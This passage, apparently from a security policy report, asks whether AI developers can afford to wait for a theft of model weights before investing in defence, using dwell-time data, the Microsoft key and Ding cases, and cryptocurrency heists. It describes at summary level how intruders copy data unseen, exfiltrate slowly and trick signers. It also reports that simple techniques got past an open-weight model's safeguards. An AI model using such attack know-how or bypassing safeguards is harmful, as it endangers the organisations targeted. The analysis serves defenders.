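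The advisory gives few details of its evidence for these claims, and at least one of its dates looks wrong. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until September 2025. It is also hard to tell how much of the Chinese companies' progress came from distillation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's success at least partly to better algorithms, of which they count distillation as only one.

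People also disagree about how good distilled models are. A White House memorandum of April 2026, quoted in Lebovic's *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (2026), said that models made by unauthorised distillation don't match the full performance of the original. Lebovic argues that this was true until a few months earlier but is not always true now, and gives the cyber capabilities of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as an example.

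If the agencies are broadly right, distillation strengthens the case for waiting. A rival that can already learn a lot from a model's answers gains less by stealing its weights. The developer also has a second chance against distillation, because it can close suspicious accounts and watch for similar behaviour when it releases its next model.

However, distillation may be one reason the measured lag is so short. The agencies advise American companies to detect these campaigns and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. If that works, open-weight models may fall further behind, and stolen weights would then keep their value longer. Weights would also become a more attractive target, because a thief can use them to generate as much training data as the thief's chips allow, and the developer can't stop this by closing an account.

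### Old models can still do harm

A model that can break into a computer doesn't lose that ability when a better model appears. The strongest evidence comes from cybersecurity. Software makers sometimes publish a fix in their source code before the update reaches users, which shows attackers where the flaw is. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 was at least six months behind the best closed models at cyber tasks.

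Defenders can make an old model less dangerous by fixing the flaws it would find. Anthropic tried to give them time to do this when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) describes Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic at first gave it only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

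About five months later, Anthropic's researchers found that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, also had strong abilities of this kind. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and has an interest in this comparison, but Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

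AISI calls the gap between closed and open models "preparation time" for defenders. If criminals had stolen Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it, defenders would have lost about five months of this time, and the developer could not have restored it. Once GLM-5.3 was public, the stolen copy would probably have added much less danger, because other criminals could download a model with similar abilities. So the added harm from a theft can shrink within months, even if the stolen model stays just as dangerous.

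Stolen weights' loss of value depends on somebody publishing a comparable model. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. If open-weight developers kept such abilities out of their models, a stolen model could remain unusually dangerous for years. Defences against a disease would probably also take longer to prepare than a software update. These concerns rest on tests and reasoning, since no known attack has involved stolen weights.

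### Using a stolen model to catch up

The worked example assumed that the stolen model never improves, but a thief can train it further. For example, Z.ai reports in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the new version uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all the gains came from post-training, the further training that follows the initial stage. GLM-5.3 came out about three months after GLM-5.2 and scored more than twice as high on tests of exploiting software flaws.

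A thief with a similarly skilled team could probably keep a stolen model competitive for longer than the table suggests. According to Bengio and colleagues, post-training is also becoming more important across the industry.

A rival that steals a model might also use it to speed up its own AI research. If the model let the rival work 25% faster for a year, the rival would make three months of extra progress and keep it after the stolen model was out of date. The theft would then affect later generations of models too.

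The 25% figure is invented, and nobody has measured this effect for stolen weights. The closest evidence comes from NSA, CISA and FBI, which say that MiniMax, one of the six companies in the advisory, used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code for its own software development. This shows that a rival thought a frontier model was useful for such work. But MiniMax got that help without stealing weights, so stealing the same model might have added little.

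A theft would probably speed up the thief's research most if the developer had kept its best model for internal use, because the thief couldn't get the same help any other way. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that AI progress will slow down, continue at its current pace, or accelerate dramatically by 2030 if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. The larger the acceleration, the weaker the argument that a stolen model is soon out of date, because even a short lead could become a long one.

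### Intruders who stay, and thefts at a decisive moment

The second chance also depends on removing the intruder. An intruder who keeps access can copy the next model when it is ready, however quickly the stolen one becomes outdated.

In the five-year example, suppose the intruder takes every new model for three years before the developer stops the theft. The developer loses all the value of those 36 months, plus the equivalent of half the lag's value as the last stolen model becomes outdated. With a six-month lag, the surviving share falls from 95% to 35%. If the intruder stays for just under two years, the share falls below 57%.

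RAND found that most intrusions by advanced groups last for years, so an intruder could plausibly steal one frontier model after another. Distillation campaigns also show that rivals want more than one generation. According to NSA, CISA and FBI, DeepSeek distilled models ranging from GPT-4 to GPT-5. But querying a public service is very different from keeping secret access to weights, and nobody has publicly documented an intruder stealing successive frontier models.

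The timing of a theft may matter too, because models don't improve at a steady pace. AISI describes the jump in cyber ability with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026 as among the largest it has seen. A thief who took either model would have gained more than one who took an average model a few months earlier.

Some people worry about a more extreme case, in which a single theft matters more than all the others combined. For instance, a government might steal a model that gives it a military advantage during a crisis, or one that can do most AI research by itself. Most of the model's value would then fall within a short period, and losing sole control of it then might decide the outcome.

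The value would have to be very concentrated in time to overturn the earlier result, at least for the developer's own interests. With a 12-month lag, if half of the five years' value falls in the year after the theft, the surviving share is 75%, so the developer still has a good deal to protect. If that half falls in the first three months, the share is about 53%, slightly below the threshold. There is little evidence about whether AI development will include a period like that, or whether anyone would recognise it in time. A well-informed thief might also choose when to steal the weights, so a developer shouldn't assume that a theft will come at an average moment.

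### Weights compared with know-how

When a developer's weights become outdated, it relies on its algorithmic insights to build a better model. If the thief took only the weights, the developer can regain its lead with techniques the thief doesn't have, but a thief who also took the techniques may be able to build a good next model of its own.

The table compares the two kinds of theft, drawing mainly on the analysis by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues.

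| | Model weights | Algorithmic insights |
|---|---|---|
| What the thief gains | A working model | A better way to build models |
| What the thief still needs | Chips and software to run the model | Enough chips, data and skilled engineers to train one |
| How long the advantage lasts | Until comparable models are available | From weeks to years, depending on the insight |
| Where the thief can find it | In very large files | In code, documents, conversations and people's memories |

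One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole the method before its publication would not have gained a model to use, but they could have made every language model they trained afterwards much more useful.

Better techniques also make up for a shortage of chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a thief who acquired a year's worth of new techniques could train an equally good model with about a third of the computing power. This would matter most to a country that can't buy enough advanced chips.

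Insights lose value too, because newer techniques can replace them and other researchers may discover them independently. A thief without enough chips and engineers may be unable to use an insight, but could sell it to someone who can. A thief who only wants to run a dangerous model has little use for training techniques and would prefer the weights.

The argument that models soon become outdated is strongest when the intruder takes one set of weights, wants them mainly for profit or a competitive lead, and then loses access. It is much weaker if the intruder also read the developer's research code and internal documents. To judge how much of a second chance it has, a developer needs to know what else the intruder copied and whether the intruder still has access.

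## Would a developer know that its weights had been copied?

A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place. The model goes on answering customers as before, so nothing prompts the developer to check for a theft.

A thief can run stolen weights on private machines, so the developer may see no sign of the theft afterward. Its best evidence is therefore traces of the break-in and copying in its own records, if it kept any.

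### Recording who reads the weights

A thief can copy a file just by reading it. The developer's own servers read the weights whenever they load the model, so a record of a read is little evidence of theft. The developer needs to know which account or machine read the weights, when, how much it read and whether it had a reason to. It also needs records of logins, administrators' commands and data leaving the network.

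Records on the machine that stores the weights may miss the theft. Companies often run many virtual machines (simulated computers) on one physical server and manage them with separate software. Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins, reports in its yearly review, *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), that an attacker who controls the management software can copy a virtual machine's whole disk without logging in to it. Security tools inside the virtual machine do not record the copying.

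*Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the management log from one such case. The intruder finished copying a virtual server in under five minutes and deleted the copy less than half an hour after starting. A company that didn't collect that log would probably have had no record of the copying.

The developer also has to keep its logs long enough. Mandiant says the standard period is 90 days, which it considers too short for the most patient intruders. It recommends sending logs to central storage immediately, because some intruders erase the ones on machines they control. It also recommends raising an alarm if a log stops unexpectedly and testing whether the most important systems produce the logs they are supposed to.

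A developer has to set up monitoring before a theft. If it starts recording only when it becomes suspicious, it can't go back and log last year's traffic. So even a developer that plans to wait for a breach has to spend money on monitoring first.

### How long intruders stay hidden

Mandiant defines dwell time as the period from an attacker's first compromise of a system to detection. In its 2025 investigations, the median was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases in which North Korean IT workers had infiltrated a company.

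These figures cover only targeted attacks that the company investigated in 2025, so they leave out every intrusion that nobody found. If defenders found 40 of every 100 intrusions, typically after two weeks, and never found the other 60, the reported median dwell time would still be two weeks.

Ransomware also pulls the median down, because criminals who want a ransom have to contact the victim. Somebody who steals weights for private use has no reason to do so. Attackers informed the victim in 44% of the ransomware cases that Mandiant investigated. Across all its cases, organisations found the first evidence themselves 52% of the time, heard from an outsider 34% of the time and heard from the attacker 14% of the time.

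Better detection can raise the median dwell time, because investigators add a long one to the statistics when they uncover an intrusion that has gone on for years. Mandiant attributes the latest rise largely to espionage and North Korean IT workers, and it can't tell from its own cases how many similar intrusions are still going on.

Yoder and colleagues found that hackers with suspected links to China spied on American law firms, technology companies and providers of online software for 393 days on average before being detected. The hackers installed BRICKSTORM, a backdoor program that lets an intruder return at will, on network equipment and on servers that manage virtual machines, where ordinary security software often doesn't run. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) adds that such equipment has little storage of its own, so investigators often find few traces on it.

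CyberScoop's *Officials warn about expansive, ongoing China espionage threat riding on Brickstorm malware* reports that in the previous four months alone, investigators had uncovered attacks on dozens of organisations, going back at least three years. In many cases the intruders had stayed longer than the victim kept its logs, and investigators couldn't establish how they had got in. In several cases the intruders had removed the backdoor, and investigators found it only in old backups. At one organisation, the intruders installed a new copy after the investigation had begun and set it to stay inactive until a date months later.

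The intruders sometimes logged in to a company's internal code repository with valid passwords and downloaded its contents. At an AI developer, the same method could expose training techniques.

The size of frontier weights protects them less if the thief has plenty of time. A thief with 122 days could send out two terabytes at about 1.5 megabits per second, less than a high-definition film stream usually needs. With 393 days, the rate falls below half a megabit per second. A defender who watches only for sudden surges would miss such a theft, but might catch it by adding up everything that leaves the relevant servers over several months.

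BRICKSTORM's victims were not frontier developers. A company that knows its weights are a target can watch a few systems very closely, and might find an intruder much sooner than a law firm would. But an intruder may not need long. In 2024, Mandiant wrote that its own red teams took five to seven days on average to reach their objectives.

### The stolen Microsoft key

In May and June 2023, hackers used a cryptographic key copied from Microsoft to read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the result of a US government inquiry, describes how the victims found out and reports that Microsoft never established how the hackers had copied the key.

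When somebody logs in to Microsoft's email service, the login system issues a digital pass signed with a secret key. The email servers check the signature and let the user in, so anyone who has the key can make their own passes. Microsoft created this key in 2016 and had planned to retire it in March 2021. It should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software also let it open the accounts of companies and government departments.

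The US State Department, not Microsoft, noticed the intrusion on 15 June 2023. Its security staff had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that raised an alert when a log of mailbox access showed something unusual. The department had this log only because it paid for a premium licence. The rule had caused false alarms before, and the activity could have been normal, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft the next day. The hackers had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

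Microsoft first assumed the hackers had stolen a password or taken over a device. On 26 June, it found they had been signing passes with Microsoft's own key. It drew up 46 hypotheses about how the hackers had got the key, including theft by an insider and a quantum computer able to break the encryption, and gave each one to a team. The teams tried to prove how the theft had happened, that it couldn't happen the same way again, and that Microsoft would now detect it. Nine months later, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the hackers had obtained the key.

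In September 2023, Microsoft said the hackers had most probably found the key during an earlier break-in, in a file of a computer's memory saved when the computer crashed. Microsoft soon realised that it had no evidence of a file containing the key. It admitted this to the Cyber Safety Review Board in November but didn't correct its public account until March 2024. For six months, anyone trying to learn from the incident was working from an unsupported explanation.

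The same group had been inside Microsoft's corporate network from April to August 2021, after getting in through the account of an engineer at a company Microsoft had bought. Microsoft thinks this break-in is probably connected to the theft of the key but has produced no specific evidence. If Microsoft is right, about two years passed before anyone noticed the theft. The Cyber Safety Review Board also couldn't rule out that the hackers had taken other keys, or that they had begun reading email before mid-May 2023, since the standard practice was to keep logs for only 30 days.

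Like model weights, a key stays in place when a thief copies it. But these hackers could benefit from the key only by presenting forged passes to Microsoft's servers, which gave the State Department something to notice. If they had never used it, Microsoft might still not know that anyone had copied it. A thief who steals weights, by contrast, can run them in private. Another difference is that Microsoft could cancel the key, after which the hackers almost immediately went back to trying to trick people out of their passwords.

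Microsoft could still learn from the breach without knowing its cause, by closing every route the hackers might plausibly have taken. That takes much more work than repairing one known fault, and a victim may still miss the route the hackers used. Microsoft could also have learned some of the lessons without a breach. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that other cloud companies already had security controls that Microsoft lacked.

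### Linwei Ding's copying at Google

According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Google logged employees' file transfers, ran a system to detect data leaving its network, and compared employees' login locations with their badge records. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, still copied confidential files for almost a year.

Ding worked on software for the data centres where Google trains AI models, so he had permission to read the files. Between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023, he copied material from them into the Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded these files, more than 1,000 in all, to a personal Google Cloud account. Prosecutors wrote that this method helped him evade immediate detection.

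Google did catch a later upload. On 2 December 2023, while in China, Ding copied more files to a second personal account. By 8 December, a Google investigator was questioning him. Ding said he had wanted evidence of his work, and he signed a statement saying he had deleted everything. He didn't mention the files he had copied earlier. He resigned on 26 December.

Around 29 December, Google learned that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing the month before as the chief executive of his own start-up. It cut off his access, searched its records of his network activity and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Investigators also found security footage of a colleague scanning Ding's badge, which had made him appear to be at the office when he was in China. By then, 19 months had passed since the first upload and nearly eight since the last one in that series.

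If Google had kept only 90 days of logs, its search would have reached back only to the end of September 2023 and missed the whole first series. FBI agents later found the files in Ding's account, but they were investigating because Google had passed on what it knew, as The Wire China reports.

Google was also lucky that Ding drew attention to himself. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official quoted by The Wire China, noted that Ding had sought investors and advertised the technology more blatantly than people in similar cases. A more discreet thief might have left Google with only the December upload and a plausible excuse for it.

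In January 2026, a federal jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets (Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). In August, the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September, the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

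The documents stolen in the Ding case described Google's AI chips and the software that runs its data centres, but did not include model weights. An engineer can paste a design document into a note, but several terabytes of weights would have to be copied some other way, and monitoring for large transfers would be more likely to detect that. The case therefore better illustrates how a developer might lose its algorithmic insights than how it might lose its weights.

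### What to infer from the absence of known thefts

Bengio and colleagues wrote that, as of December 2025, there was no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights, although AI companies had reported other breaches. The 2023 Llama leak is consistent with this because Meta had distributed those weights itself.

The closest case since then is the October 2026 break-in at Fireworks AI, but it isn't clear that the criminals kept a copy of any weights, and Fireworks isn't a frontier developer. No theft of a frontier developer's weights appears to have become public by early December 2026.

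The absence of news about a theft is more reassuring the more likely a theft would be to become known. Suppose, using invented figures, that before hearing any news we put the chance that somebody has stolen a frontier model's weights at 20%, and the chance that such a theft would have become known by now at 30%. In 1,000 imaginary worlds, a theft happens in 200, and the public hears about it in 60. That leaves 140 worlds with a secret theft and 800 with no theft. If we have heard nothing, the chance of a theft is therefore 140 out of 940, or about 15%.

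Hearing nothing lowers the estimated chance that a theft occurred only from 20% to 15%. If a theft had a 90% chance of becoming known, hearing nothing would lower the estimate to about 2%.

The 30% is the chance that the developer notices the theft multiplied by the chance that the news then gets out. For example, a developer might notice half of all thefts, and 60% of those might become public. OpenAI noticed its forum intrusion but kept it private. A developer can judge better than the public whether its weights were stolen, because it knows whether it has found anything. With a 50% chance of noticing, a developer that has found nothing can lower its estimate of the chance of theft from 20% to about 11%.

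Hearing nothing about a theft is probably stronger evidence that criminals haven't stolen the weights than that states haven't. A criminal would want to sell the weights or access to the model, and might have to advertise to strangers, but a government could restrict the model to a small group of people with security clearances. Many of RAND's experts say that most top-level state operations stay secret, so the 30% may be too high for a state.

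The estimate may also be too low. Running a frontier model at scale takes many chips and many engineers, any of whom might talk. Western intelligence agencies watch for this kind of activity, and security researchers could recognise a familiar model by its answers. The chance of discovery grows over time, so the absence of reports is stronger evidence that no weights were stolen in 2023 than that none were stolen last month. The public first heard of Ding's copying when prosecutors charged him in March 2024, about 22 months after his first upload.

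### The ten-year example with thefts that nobody notices

The ten-year example (income of 50 a year, defence at 10 a year, a 30% chance of a real threat) assumed that the owner would notice a theft. If a theft took only one year's income, waiting for one before starting to defend cost 42 on average, compared with 100 for defending from the start.

Now suppose that the owner either notices the first theft at once or never notices, and that an unnoticed thief comes back every year. If the owner notices, it loses 50 and pays 90 for nine years of defence, or 140 in total. If not, it loses all 500. With d as the chance of noticing, the average cost of waiting is:

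0.3 × (140 × d + 500 × (1 − d)) = 150 − 108d

This is less than 100 only if d, the owner's chance of noticing a theft, is above about 0.46. Below that, the owner should defend from the start, even though no single theft does lasting damage.

An owner that notices nothing in the first year of waiting also has to decide whether to keep waiting. The last column of the table is based on the same reasoning as for the absence of known thefts.

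| Chance of noticing a theft | Average cost of waiting | Chance that a thief is at work after a year in which the owner notices nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 150 | 30% |
| 30% | 118 | 23% |
| 50% | 96 | 18% |
| 70% | 74 | 11% |
| 100% | 42 | 0% |

If the owner had a 30% chance of noticing a theft and has seen no sign of one, there is still a 23% chance that a thief is taking 50 a year. The expected loss over the remaining nine years is about 104, while defence over the same period would cost 90, so the owner should buy the defence.

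Discovering a theft late is much better than never discovering it. If the owner always discovers the thief, but only after k years of thefts, the average loss from waiting is 30 + 12k, which stays below 100 for delays of up to five years. On these assumptions, a dwell time of 122 days would hardly matter. The number of intrusions that nobody ever finds matters most, and dwell-time statistics leave those out.

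A theft of weights usually does some lasting damage, so the owner needs a higher chance of noticing it for waiting to be worthwhile. If s is the share of later value that survives a noticed theft, and an unnoticed thief eventually takes everything, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of noticing, d, is above 50 ÷ (135s − 27). For lags of 6 and 18 months, where the surviving shares were 95% and 85%, d must be above 49% and 57% respectively. At a surviving share of about 57%, the owner would have to be certain of noticing. If the first theft takes everything, noticing it doesn't reduce the loss from waiting.

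Nobody has published a good estimate of d, the share of weight thefts that a frontier developer would detect. Mandiant's figure of 52% for cases in which organisations found the first evidence themselves leaves out intrusions that nobody found, so it isn't an estimate of d. A developer could estimate its own figure by staging thefts and counting how many its staff detect. Some red teams at other organisations have gone unnoticed.

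Better monitoring helps whether or not the owner waits. Raising d from 30% to 60% cuts the average cost of waiting from 118 to 85, making it cheaper than a ten-year commitment to defence.

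## What do cryptocurrency thefts show about learning from irreversible losses?

Cryptocurrency exchanges, which hold and trade digital coins for customers, have a long record of irreversible losses. State-backed thieves have stolen billions of dollars from them, and some of the victims are still in business. Their experience shows how much an organisation can learn from a breach when it can't recover the stolen asset.

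### Why a victim can't reverse the transfer

A blockchain is a ledger of transfers that many computers store and check. Each owner controls their coins with a private key, a secret number used to sign transfers. The computers check that a signature is valid, but they can't tell whether the owner or a thief made it. Once they have accepted a transfer and recorded later ones, undoing it would require most of the network to agree. The users of Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, agreed to this once, in 2016, after a thief drained an investment fund, but an exchange can't count on such help.

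The main exception is stablecoins, whose issuers promise to keep each coin at a fixed value, usually one dollar. An issuer can stop a particular account from moving its coins. Bitcoin and Ether, the two largest cryptocurrencies, have no issuer, so nobody can freeze them in a thief's own account, though an exchange can still hold any that the thief sends to it.

North Korea has stolen more cryptocurrency than any other known thief. Radcliffe reports in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that US officials see these thefts as a way for the country to evade sanctions, obtain foreign currency and pay for weapons. A large exchange holds billions of dollars that anyone with the right keys can move in minutes, with no bank that might refuse the payment.

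The thieves don't have to launder the money themselves. TraderTraitor is the US government's name for the North Korean group behind several of the largest thefts. A researcher quoted in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) says the group quickly passes stolen coins to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. The launderers then bear the risk that somebody will freeze the coins.

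### The Bybit theft of February 2025

On 21 February 2025, thieves took nearly $1.5 billion in Ether from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea, according to Coinspeaker's *FBI Confirms North Korean Hackers Behind Record $1.5 Billion Bybit Theft*.

Bybit kept the coins in a cold wallet, an account whose keys stay offline, and several people had to approve each transfer. NCC Group's *In depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack* and Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit crypto theft* explain how the thieves got past both protections:

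1. They tricked their way into a computer used by a developer at Safe{Wallet}, the supplier whose software Bybit used to manage the wallet.
2. From there, they added hidden code to the web page on which Bybit's staff reviewed transfers. The page worked normally for everyone else.
3. Bybit's staff saw what looked like a routine internal transfer and approved it.
4. Their approval actually gave the thieves control of the wallet, which the thieves then emptied.

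The signatures were genuine, so the blockchain accepted them. Software that looks for suspicious transfers may not help much against this kind of deception either, because the transfer can look like normal business.

Bybit stayed open and borrowed from other exchanges to cover the missing Ether, so its customers didn't bear the loss. It got very little of the money back. In April 2025, its chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that less than 4% of the stolen funds had been frozen and that more than a quarter could no longer be traced.

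DL News reports that investigators found no sign of a break-in at Bybit. Safe{Wallet}, Bybit's wallet supplier, rebuilt its systems and replaced all its credentials, which closed the route the thieves had used. But Bybit had its own weakness, because its staff relied on Safe{Wallet}'s web page to see what they were signing. An exchange can reduce this risk by checking the contents of each transfer on a separate device.

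### The Binance theft of October 2026

Twenty months later, thieves took more than four times as much from Binance, the world's largest exchange. On 29 October 2026, they moved about $6.36 billion out of its accounts on ten blockchains, most of it in about 20 minutes, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*. The FBI again blamed North Korea, which denies it.

This time the thieves had taken billions of dollars in stablecoins, which can be frozen, so they had to hurry. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) describes how they moved $500 million of these coins to an account that began swapping them for Ether, which nobody could freeze. In nearly 20 minutes, they turned $325 million of stablecoins into $285 million of Ether, giving up about 12% of the value. Less than an hour after the theft began, the first freezes stopped them from swapping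 much more.

Tether, the largest stablecoin issuer, froze at least $1.57 billion, and its rival Circle froze around $800 million, according to the writer Molly White's count, quoted in Tsai's *Binance Heist* (2026). By 23 November, the US government had helped to freeze, seize or return more than $2.9 billion, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion* (2026). That is about 46% of the total, compared with less than 4% for Bybit after two months.

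Much of the difference between the Bybit and Binance thefts comes from what the thieves took, though exchanges and police may also have become faster at responding since Bybit. Bybit lost Ether, while Binance lost a mixture that included many stablecoins, which their issuers can freeze. The day after the Binance theft, TRM Labs estimated that the thieves still held $2.4 billion in coins that no issuer could freeze.

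Freezing stolen coins also doesn't return them to their owners. The Department of Justice had to go to court to forfeit $1.1 billion of the frozen coins, a step towards returning them. An Abu Dhabi court order allows Binance to freeze up to $6.5 billion linked to the suspected thieves (Malinga, 2026, *Binance secures order to freeze stolen $6.5bn crypto*). Such an order can help against a company that holds stolen coins, but it can't move Ether out of a thief's own account.

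Binance closed for several days, replaced the stolen coins from its reserves and promised to cover all customers' losses. Some of its biggest rivals rushed to help (Roberts, *The $6.3 billion Binance hack*, 2026). Customers still withdrew billions of dollars (Information Age, *Binance users withdraw billions after cryptocurrency hack*, 2026).

White put Binance's emergency fund at around $1.3 billion. If Binance gets back only the $2.9 billion, it will have to find roughly another $2 billion from its own money, which few companies could do.

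### Do the victims learn?

Binance had a warning before the hack. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June 2026, an engineer on the company's wallet team downloaded a developer tool that contained malware. Binance detected the infection, replaced the engineer's computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned what he worked on and who his colleagues were.

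In September, the attackers approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job. Someone posing as a project director at an invented company interviewed him over several rounds and then asked him to download a coding test, which contained more malware. On 20 October, they used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to make Binance's signing service approve the transfers.

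Binance noticed the first intrusion and fixed the obvious problem, but the theft came less than five months later. After Binance cleaned the one computer, the attackers still had what they had learned about its staff. Binance could also have learned from Bybit, where the thieves had started with a developer's computer too and ended with genuine signatures.

Binance said it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026. We don't know how serious they were, and Binance has an incentive to publicize them. If even a few were real attempts at a large theft, its security worked most of the time, but that wasn't enough because one success was worth more than $6 billion to the attackers.

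Several exchanges have had more than one theft. Binance itself lost 7,000 bitcoins, then worth about $40 million, in 2019. Upbit, a South Korean exchange, lost Ether worth about $50 million in November 2019 and other coins worth roughly $30 million in November 2025. Mt. Gox, once the most popular Bitcoin exchange, had suffered several breaches by 2013, according to CoinDesk's *45 percent of bitcoin exchanges fail study finds*. Mt. Gox collapsed in early 2014, and many of its customers lost their money.

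An exchange that is robbed twice may still have learned from the first theft. Upbit went six years between its two large thefts and lost less in the second. Better security could explain this, but so could luck. Attackers also improve, so an exchange may be much better defended than it was six years ago and still be no safer.

Other exchanges close after a theft and cannot apply anything they learned from it. DMM Bitcoin, a Japanese exchange, lost about $300 million in May 2024. Its parent group provided the money to cover customers' losses, but DMM Bitcoin then closed and transferred its accounts to another company.

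### How often exchanges fail

Survivors such as Bybit and Binance are unusually large, so their examples may be too hopeful. In *Beware the middleman*, Moore and Christin studied 40 early Bitcoin exchanges, of which 18 had closed by 2013. They used survival analysis, which estimates how long exchanges last and what makes them last longer. It can include exchanges that are still open, even though their final lifetimes are unknown.

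They estimated that half of all exchanges would close within 381 days of opening. Busier exchanges were less likely to close, but thieves were more likely to breach them because they were better targets. According to D Magazine, an exchange that handled 275 bitcoins a day had a 20% chance of a breach, and one that handled 5,570 a day had a 70% chance.

Of the 18 closed exchanges, six had repaid their customers and five had not. Moore and Christin couldn't tell whether the other seven had. The study covers a young and chaotic industry in which some owners were frauds, and 40 exchanges are too few to show how much a breach by itself raises the risk of closure.

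Closures remained common as the industry grew. In *Cryptocurrency Exchange Closure Revisited (Again)*, Mukherjee and Moore examined 822 exchanges that operated between 2010 and 2022 and found that 40% had shut down. Most new businesses are fragile, so we can't blame theft for all of these closures. But anyone who studies only the exchanges still open will overestimate how well exchanges recover from theft.

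The wider market has been more resilient than individual exchanges. Moore and Christin found that, with two possible exceptions, Bitcoin's price moved independently of the hacks and scams that had become public by 2013. People who lose confidence in one exchange can move to another, so the industry can learn from a failure even if the exchange that failed can't.

### Did losses fall after the large thefts?

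If the industry had learned from its worst thefts, we might expect losses to fall afterwards, and for a while they seemed to. In the first half of 2026, thieves took $972 million worldwide, of which $643 million went to North Korea, according to TRM Labs figures reported in RYT9's *แฮกเกอร์เกาหลีเหนือโกยเงิน 643 ล้านดอลลาร์จากการขโมยคริปโทฯ ครึ่งปีแรก*. The worldwide total was about a third less than the Bybit theft alone.

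Then thieves took more than $387 million from the exchange Bitget and $6.36 billion from Binance. By 30 October, TRM Labs estimated that North Korea had stolen $7.4 billion in 2026, compared with about $5.4 billion in the previous nine years combined.

| North Korean thefts, as estimated by TRM Labs | Amount |
|---|---|
| 2017 to 2025 | About $5.4 billion |
| January to June 2026 | $0.64 billion |
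| January to 30 October 2026 | $7.4 billion |
| All thefts since 2017 | $12.8 billion |

Five very large thefts account for $9.1 billion of the $12.8 billion total. A half-year of low losses or a single day of huge ones is therefore weak evidence that security across exchanges has improved or worsened.

North Korea's share of the losses also rose, from 7% in 2020 to 85% in 2026, according to TRM Labs. Most of the recent jump comes from the Binance theft. We calculate from the same figures that without it, the 2026 share would be about 44%, which is still much higher than in 2020.

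品傳媒's *北韓駭客占今年加密駭案損失近89%* (2026) reports a similar rise in Chainalysis's estimates of North Korean hackers' share of cryptocurrency hacking losses, from 15% in 2021 to almost 89% in 2026. Over the same period, the average loss per attack rose from about $51 million to $186 million.

One possible explanation is that exchanges have become better at stopping ordinary criminals but still can't reliably stop a state. That would fit RAND's security levels. But North Korea may simply have put more effort into these thefts, and exchanges may hold more money than they used to. The totals include only what thieves took, so they don't show what share of attacks failed or what share of the industry's money was lost.

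### Coins compared with model weights

We can learn about frontier developers from cryptocurrency exchanges only where stealing cryptocurrency is like stealing model weights. Both kinds of theft can be irreversible, but they differ in most other ways.

| | Stolen coins | Copied model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Does the owner still have the asset? | No | Yes, but it no longer has sole control |
| Will the owner notice? | Usually within minutes or hours, because the coins are gone | Perhaps never |
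| Can others see what the thief does next? | Often, because transfers appear on a public ledger | No, if the thief runs the model in private |
| What is the loss worth? | The market price of the coins | Nobody knows, because sole control has no market price |
| Can money replace what was lost? | Yes, the owner can buy identical coins | No, sole control isn't for sale |
| Can anyone disable the stolen asset? | Sometimes, if it has an issuer or reaches a cooperative company | Not once the thief has a readable copy |

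The best support for the thesis is that exchanges recover from thefts by replacing the stolen currency. One Ether is as good as another, so Bybit could borrow what it needed and repay it later. An exchange can also estimate its largest possible loss in advance and build an emergency fund. An AI developer could save money for lawsuits or lost sales, but no fund or loan from a rival would restore its sole control of a stolen model.

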